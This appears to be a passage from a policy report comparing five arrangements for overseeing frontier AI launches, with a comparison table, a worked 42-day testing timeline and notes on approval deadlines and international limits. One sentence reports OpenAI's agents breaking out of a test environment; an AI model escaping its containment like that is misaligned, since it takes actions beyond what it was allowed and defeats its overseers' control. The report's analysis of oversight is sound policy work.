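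| The company decides | Its staff and any chosen partners | Its executives | The same day | Nobody outside the company |
| The government tests and advises | Also government testers, if the company invites them | Only the company's executives | The same day, if the testers persuade them | Nobody, because officials make no binding decision |
| The government must approve | The company and the reviewing agency | The agency | Before launch | The company, if the law allows it |
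| Assessors verify under law | The company and the assessors inside it | The executives, or an agency or court if the law gives it that power | Days for a warning, perhaps months for a court order | The company |
| Countries agree limits | The company, its government and any countries that share results | The company's own government | Not before late 2027 on Burnham's timetable | Other countries, if the agreement gives them a way |

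If a launch is planned for day 42 and government testers receive the model 30 days before, they start on day 12. They might need two weeks to read the records of 100 test runs, which leaves 16 days to fix any problems they find and test the model again. If the testers can only advise, the company may launch on day 42 with this work unfinished.

If the government must approve a model's launch, the law has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Letting the company go ahead rewards it for handing over information slowly, but making it wait could delay a safe and useful model for months because the agency is short of staff.

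Approving releases also does nothing about the 42 days in which staff already use the model. A model that is dangerous even without criminal misuse could cause an accident in that time, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Assessors inside the company could see the danger earlier. The law Amodei proposes would also make the company wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to build its successor, whereas Anthropic's current voluntary rule would let it start on day 14.

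An international limit based only on perplexity might miss the model if the jump came from reinforcement learning, because the pre-training loss would hardly change. The company could then continue, so countries would need to test the finished model as well.

People outside the United States have the least say in all five cases. Under the first four arrangements, a Canadian hospital that wanted the launch stopped, or wanted access to protect its own systems, could not appeal to anyone unless American law gave foreigners that right. An international agreement could let Canada's government raise the matter for the hospital, but Burnham has not yet proposed a body to hear it.
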